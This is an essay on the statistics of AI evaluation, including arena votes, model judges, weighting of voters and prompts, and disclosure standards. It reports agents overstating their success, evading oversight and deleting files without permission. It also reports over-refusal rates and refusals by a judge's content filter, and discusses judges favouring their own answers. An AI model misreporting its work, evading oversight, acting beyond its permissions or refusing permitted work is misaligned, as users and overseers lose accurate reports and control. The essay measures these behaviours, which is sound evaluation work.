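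A sample of 90,000 sessions is fairly small for ranking 27 models on rare faults, so small differences on the Alignment Index could be due to chance. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model had about 3,300. Zhang found severe cases of two faults, overstating success and evading oversight, each in around 2% of sessions. At that rate, a model would produce about 67 cases of each fault, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%.

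### How users' tasks decide which faults appear

An agent can't delete a file without permission if nobody gives it any files. The rate of a fault in ordinary use is therefore

share of sessions in which the fault is possible × how often it happens in those sessions

Arena published a breakdown of 160,480 agent tasks from one week in 2026. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research at 10.8%, planning at 10.6% and work with images or video at 10.2%. Agents used at least one tool in 75.6% of sessions, ran commands in 41.1% and searched the web in 27.1%.

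Suppose a model deletes something without permission in 2% of the sessions in which it runs commands. With Arena's mix of tasks, it would do so in about 0.8% of all sessions. Without any change in the model, the rate would be 2% at a software company whose agents always run commands and zero at a help desk where the agent has no access to files.

Counting only the sessions with commands would not solve this, because the agent often decides whether to run one. An agent that runs unnecessary commands would add many safe sessions to its total and lower its apparent rate. A fairer comparison would give every model the same kinds of task, chosen before the agent starts work.

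Task length also affects how safe a model appears. Agents in Arena's sample used an average of 16.5 tool calls per session. If each call had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious fault, about 1.6% of sessions of that length would contain at least one. With 100 calls, the share would be nearly 10%. A model could therefore look much less safe with users who give it long projects, even if its chance of a fault per call were the same.

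Users also determine what an agent has permission to do. Arena found that most people begin by handing over a whole job and take more control after seeing the first response. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up this folder" has authorized at least some deletions, while someone who asks it to list the files has not. The same action can therefore be correct in one session and a fault in another, so whoever grades a session has to decide what the user had authorized.

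### Whose judgment a model judge applies

Models are good at some kinds of grading. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three model judges checked whether AI systems had refused to translate or summarize sensitive material. Their agreement was about 0.98, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less about whether an answer contained a disclaimer (0.75 to 0.80). They agreed only roughly about quality, so the researchers dropped it as a measure.

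Refusals are harder to identify in ordinary chats. Kireyev labeled them with a small OpenAI model and used another model, WildGuard, as a backup. The two models agreed on 89% of the answers that both had labeled. Much of that agreement may be due to chance, because two judges that each called a random 10% of answers refusals would agree 82% of the time.

The backup was necessary because OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the material its model was supposed to label. A safety test could have the same problem if its judge refuses to assess the most harmful conversations, and the test would then omit some of the cases that matter most.

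Recognizing a refusal is also much easier than deciding whether it was right. The best-known evidence that model judges agree with people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, according to *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026). But refusals are too rare for that figure to show much about agreement on them. In the Arena votes that Pasch studied, 2.7% of answers were ethical refusals, so at most 5.4% of battles contained one. A judge could disagree with the voters in all of those battles and still reach 80% overall by agreeing with them in about 85% of the others.

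Model judges have biases too. The 2023 study found that a judge's verdict could change when the two answers swapped places, especially on open questions such as writing tasks. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those responses. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, the same model acting as judge would choose them in 68%. Arena's safety leaderboard uses separate models as graders, which should reduce this bias, though a grader may still favor answers from a model with similar training.

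How a judge scores refusals can also change a ranking. Arena's voters penalize ethical refusals so heavily that a model that refuses 10% of prompts trails an otherwise equally good one by about 24 rating points. If a model judge's penalty were half as large, the gap would be about 12 points. Neither figure is right for every purpose. A model judge, like any outside rater, has no access to the user's reasons for asking, and its standard comes from its training and the researchers' instructions.

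The instructions given to a judge can matter more than whether the judge is a person or a model. Arena's voters choose the answer that best meets their needs, but its safety graders decide whether an agent helped with a request that Arena has already classed as harmful. A person given the graders' instructions might agree with the model judge, even if they would have voted against a refusal as an Arena voter.

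The most important judgment behind the safety leaderboard may therefore be Arena's decision, before any model ran, about which 735 requests deserved a refusal. Some requests about breaking into a computer come from security consultants who have their clients' permission. Suppose a tenth of the 735 requests were legitimate like these, and a model helped with all of them but only 5% of the others. The leaderboard would show a compliance rate of 14.5%, nearly three times the model's true rate of helping with harmful requests, and would rank the model as less safe than one that also refused the consultants.

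## Correcting for who was sampled, and what to report

An analyst who knows a sample is skewed can try to correct for this by giving some votes more weight than others. Every such correction needs information that many evaluations don't collect, and a correction built on bad assumptions produces a figure that looks as precise as one built on sound assumptions.

### Weighting voters to match a population

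The standard way to correct a skewed group of voters is *post-stratification*, which replaces each group's share of the sample with its share of the target population:

corrected result = Σ (group's share of the target population × group's result in the sample)

In an invented test, 1,000 people each vote once on a sensitive request that one model refuses and another answers. Of these voters, 800 are under 40, and 10% of them favor the refusal. The other 200 are older, and 30% of them favor it. The refusal gets 80 + 60 = 140 votes, or 14%. If only 45% of the target population is under 40, the corrected figure is

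0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 30% = 21%

The analyst would get the same answer by giving each younger voter a weight of 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.5625 and each older voter a weight of 0.55 / 0.20 = 2.75. Unequal weights make a result less precise, because more than half of it now depends on 200 people. Statisticians describe the loss with an *effective sample size*:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / (800 × 0.5625² + 200 × 2.75²) ≈ 566

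The corrected figure is therefore roughly as precise as one from 566 people in the right proportions. The 95% margin of error grows from about 2.2 percentage points to about 3.6. If the correction is right, the wider margin is worth accepting because the correction removes a seven-point error.

Post-stratification requires knowing which group each voter belongs to, so it can't be done with Arena's public data. Petrova and colleagues could weight HUMAINE's results to the US and UK censuses because they had recorded who took part.

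The analyst also needs to know what share of the target population each group makes up. A census counts residents, so it suits questions about what the public wants. A company that sells a chatbot to accountants should weight to its customers instead, and may have to survey them first.

Matching several traits at once leaves few voters in each combination. Three age groups, four levels of education and five regions make 60 combinations, or cells, so 1,000 voters would average about 17 per cell, and some cells would probably have none. Sorting the votes by ten types of prompt as well would make 600 cells. Analysts can merge cells or use a multilevel model that shares information between them, but both methods assume that neighboring cells are alike.

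### What no weight can repair

If a group is absent from the sample, there are no votes to weight. Suppose people over 75 make up 10% of the target population but none took part, and the corrected figure for everyone else is 21%. The true figure could be anywhere from 18.9%, if nobody over 75 favors the refusal, to 28.9%, if all of them do. An analyst might assume that they would vote like people in their sixties, which may be sensible, but the data can't support that assumption.

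The voters sampled from a group can also be unrepresentative of that group. The 200 older voters in the example chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, so many of them might be retired engineers. If half of all older people would favor the refusal, the true figure is 0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 50% = 32%, but the correction still gives 21%. Recruiting another 2,000 older voters through the same site would narrow the margin of error without removing this bias.

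Weighting can even increase the error. If older people in general favored the refusal only 10% of the time, as younger people do, the true figure would be 10%. The raw result of 14% would be four points too high, and the weighted result of 21% would be 11 points too high, because weighting would nearly triple the influence of the unusual older voters in the sample.

The votes alone don't show which of these cases applies. An evaluator could check by recruiting a small group of older people another way, such as by mail, and having them and the site's older voters judge the same answers. A large gap between the two groups' judgments would show that the site's older voters differ from other voters in more than age.

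### Reweighting the prompts

Prompts are easier to reweight than voters because the platform records what people typed. The simplest approach is a separate leaderboard for each category of prompt, so that a programmer can look at coding and a novelist at creative writing.

Model rankings can change a great deal with the category of prompt. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the 135,634 votes in Arena's 2025 release into 53 categories of prompt. The ranking in some categories, such as home maintenance, was almost the same as the overall one, with a correlation above 0.93, but in data processing and analysis the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A company using the overall ranking to choose a model to clean up its sales records could easily have overlooked them.

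Small categories produce noisy rankings, however. An average category in this dataset has about 2,560 votes. Each vote compares two models, so each of the 53 models appears about 97 times and gets roughly 70 decided votes, which gives its win rate a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Jung and colleagues repeated their sorting with different settings and found that mostly the same prompts fell into the categories with unusual rankings. This suggests the sorting is reliable, but they used the same votes each time, so the check can't rule out chance in the votes. Some of the differences are too large for chance to explain. MiniMax M1, for example, ranked 19th overall but first in math, where it won 138 of 168 decided votes.

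*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rank models on a narrow set of prompts without collecting thousands of votes on those prompts. The researchers trained a language model on Arena votes to take a prompt and output a Bradley–Terry score for every model being ranked. Because the language model was trained on all the votes together, votes on one tax question can improve its predictions for another. A hospital could enter a sample of its own prompts and get a predicted ranking for them.

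Averaging models' scores across prompts can give a different win rate from averaging their predicted results. If two models are level on one prompt and four units apart on another, their average gap is two units, which implies an 88% win rate. But the stronger model should win 50% of votes on the first prompt and 98% on the second, an average of 74%. A leaderboard meant to describe votes on both prompts should match the 74%.

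This method changes the prompts but keeps Arena's voters. The hospital would learn which answers to its nurses' questions Arena's visitors would probably prefer, not which ones the nurses would prefer. If Arena's visitors mark down a refusal that a nurse would consider correct, that refusal will also count against the model in the predicted ranking. The predictions are also likely to be least accurate for prompts unlike any asked on Arena, which may include the hospital's most specialized ones.

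Jung and colleagues propose letting readers set the weights themselves. Their interface shows the categories as a tree. A reader picks the relevant ones, looks at example prompts, decides how much each category should count, and sees the ranking change. A team building a tutoring app could drop software development, remove university-level physics and give extra weight to explanations for teenagers.

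Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI models tried the interface in 45-minute interviews, and Jung and colleagues concluded that it made the rankings more transparent. A study this small can show that people understand such a tool, but not that they choose better models with it. Readers who set their own weights can also easily find a mix that puts a favorite model first. A company that uses its own weights to justify a purchase should choose them before it sees the ranking.

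Reweighting categories cannot fix bad judgments within them. Jung and colleagues picked out math questions with a definite answer and used two AI models to check the responses. When one response was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. A school that gave math all the weight would still be relying on those votes. Voters also picked a winner in 79% of the more than 1,000 battles where the prompt was only a greeting like "hi there", although the answers were often almost identical. A reader can at least exclude those battles by giving greetings no weight.

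### Adjusting for style, and why refusals are different

Arena's style control is a different kind of correction. It estimates how much voters favor certain features of an answer and takes that effect out of the models' scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each feature. With length alone, it becomes

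P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − c × d))

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The fit estimates c, the value voters place on length, together with the models' scores. Dividing by the total length makes a 20-word gap matter more between short answers. The value of d is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words.

Length mattered much more than headings, bold text or lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell below most leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

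The adjustment works only if style and quality are separate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may also be a better one, for instance when a model writes out its reasoning. The same problem arises on Scale AI's leaderboard, which also adjusts for loading time. Scale found that voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. Adjusting for this lowered the ranks of models that reason before answering. If the extra time produced better answers, the adjustment understated the quality of those models.

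Li and colleagues mention that the formula could also include words associated with refusal. The analyst would only need to add a term equal to 1 when only model A refuses, −1 when only model B does, and 0 otherwise. The resulting scores would estimate how the models would compare if neither refused more than the other.

This removes the behavior that a safety study is meant to measure, much as leaving out every battle with a refusal does. The 24-point gap between a model that refuses 10% of prompts and an equally good one that never refuses would shrink to about zero, no matter what kinds of requests the first model refused.

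Adjusting for the prompt's language is reasonable because the visitor chooses it before either model answers, whereas a refusal is something the model does. In their study of drift, Chen and colleagues likewise treat a prompt's language and content as background conditions. They treat refusals and answer length as outcomes of the models and add those controls separately.

The refusal term is worth reporting rather than discarding. Its size measures how strongly voters penalize refusals, and the difference between a model's scores with and without the term shows how much refusing lowers that model's score. Estimating separate terms for harmful and harmless prompts would be better still, because a safety researcher would welcome a penalty for refusing to give a soup recipe but not one for refusing to write malware.

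### How far the best model depends on the user

Even a perfectly weighted sample produces an average, and the model that suits the average person may not suit most people. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how often this happens. Using about 128,000 English battles from Arena, they modeled how votes depend on an answer's accuracy, its style, the model that wrote it and the prompt, and let tastes vary between users. They then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from the estimated range and worked out which of ten models each would like best.

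Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average appeal, but it was not the best choice for 53% of the simulated users. People disagreed even about minor formatting. A user with average tastes preferred an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users preferred the answer without the table.

The 53% sounds more dramatic than it is, because giving every user their own best model won only 55% of comparisons against giving everyone Gemini. Users who already liked Gemini best count as ties, so the rest would have preferred their own best model to Gemini about 59% of the time, and for many of them Gemini was a close second.

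Matching the answer to both the user and the prompt helped more. A system that picked from all ten answers using information about the user's tastes won 65% of comparisons against Gemini, while one that picked without any information about the user won 54%. The models it picked had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with Gemini's 70.

These are predictions, and no real person voted on the personalized choices. Fradkin and colleagues also didn't follow individuals over time. Arena links only some battles to the same voter, so they inferred the range of tastes from the overall pattern of votes. They acknowledge that some of the apparent disagreement between people may come from the same person wanting different things on different days. If so, fewer than 53% of users would have a lasting favorite other than Gemini.

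The study also does not show how much people differ over refusals, because none of its 13 answer features records whether the model refused. The AI judge that scored accuracy gave its lowest marks to answers that failed to address a factual question, so some refusals were probably scored as inaccurate.

Personalization would in any case be a poor way to settle disagreements about safety. A system that learned each user's tastes from their votes could reasonably give tables to people who like them, but it could also send a man who wants to frighten his former partner to the model most likely to help him.

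### Frozen reference pairs

Weights can't correct for people changing their standards, as Arena's voters did between 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in every round of testing. If people judge those models more harshly than before, the change must come from the people, their prompts or the site. The analyst can measure the change on these *frozen reference pairs* and subtract it from the results for other models:

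corrected change = change for the tested model − change for the reference pairs over the same period

Suppose users rejected 12% of a chatbot's answers last year and 20% this year, while their rejection rate for models that hadn't changed rose from 15% to 21%. Six points of the chatbot's eight-point increase are probably due to users' rising standards. The other two may reflect a real decline in its answers.

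Chen and colleagues tested the method on 18 unchanged models, estimating the shift for each model only from pairs that didn't include it. Before the correction, the share of "both are bad" votes on these models' pairs rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. Afterward, it rose by 0.19. The corrected figure should have been zero because the models hadn't changed, so the method removed most of the false decline. Four of the models still had a statistically significant trend after the correction.

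Fixing one model's score doesn't achieve the same thing. LMArena held an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points to plot other models' scores over time. This keeps the scale in place, but if voters came to dislike something particular to Mixtral, every other model would appear to improve.

The subtraction assumes that attitudes to the tested model and the reference models shift by the same amount, which is doubtful for refusals. If the reference models almost never refuse, they can't show whether people have become more tolerant of refusals. A safety evaluation would need reference pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies, covering both harmful and harmless requests.

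Chen and colleagues suggest that saved prompts and answers would make a stricter reference than unchanged models, which still receive new prompts. Saved prompts would hold the task fixed, but voters would be judging answers to someone else's request. An evaluator could use both references, since each covers a weakness in the other.

Chen and colleagues also recommend asking in every comparison which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. They don't think evaluators should always remove the drift. If people now expect more from a chatbot, an answer that satisfied them two years ago may no longer be good enough, so a report should give both the current figure and the corrected one.

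### What a reported result should disclose

Corrections depend on information that only the evaluator has, so others can check or redo them only if the evaluator publishes it. A report on a preference evaluation that supports a safety claim should include at least the following.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The target population | A sample is skewed only in relation to the people and uses it is meant to describe. |
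| The source of the prompts, including instructions and filtering | The same people ask about different things when their instructions change. |
| How voters were recruited, any pay, and limits on repeat voting | Volunteers may differ from the public, and a few keen ones can cast many votes. |
| The share of sensitive prompts, with a definition | Most disagreement about refusals comes from these prompts. |
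| Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, separately | A combined rate can be the same for a careful model and a reckless one. |
| Results by group, with the number of people in each | An average can hide a group that judges differently, and a small group's result may be noise. |
| The number of battles that ended without a vote | People may be more or less likely to vote after a refusal. |
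| The range of results under plausible mixes | The ranking may depend on a mix that nobody knows exactly. |

Some platforms already publish part of this. Scale AI reports its users' ages, education, continents and languages, and allows each verified person only one account. The report should also state whether people or a model gave the verdicts, because a reader could mistake a model-judged ranking, such as Arena's AutoEvals, for a new set of votes.

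Missing votes are easy to overlook because a win rate doesn't show them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 battles in which one model refuses, 600 end in a vote, and the refusal wins 60 of those, or 10%. The refusal's share of all 1,000 would be 6% if everyone who left without voting had preferred the other answer, and 46% if they had all preferred the refusal. Neither extreme is likely, but readers can't judge how far to trust the 10% unless they know that 400 battles ended without a vote. The vote and conversation totals in Arena (2026) don't show how many battles went without a vote, because many of the conversations involved only one model.

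The range of results under plausible mixes of voters and prompts is the most useful item for a reader whose users differ from the sample. In the post-stratification example, support for the refusal is 24% if 30% of the target population is under 40, and 18% if 60% is. An evaluator who isn't sure of the population's age mix should report that range as well as the 21%. Evaluators should also report a range for prompts, because a small change in the share of sensitive ones can reverse the order of two closely matched models. Arena already shows the best and worst rank each model could have given its confidence interval. A second range could show how the ranks change with different mixes of prompts and voters, which the confidence interval doesn't cover.

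Reporting these details also limits what a summary can claim. The older Arena votes on refusals support a narrow statement: "In about 50,000 single-prompt battles on Chatbot Arena in 2023 and 2024, visitors who chose to vote preferred an ethical refusal of their own request to a normal answer only 4% of the time." A company might summarize the same votes as "The public prefers AI models with fewer safety restrictions," but nobody recorded who the visitors were, so the votes can't be attributed to the public. They also don't measure opinion of safety restrictions in general, because a moderation tool found nothing unsafe in 70% of the prompts that drew those refusals.
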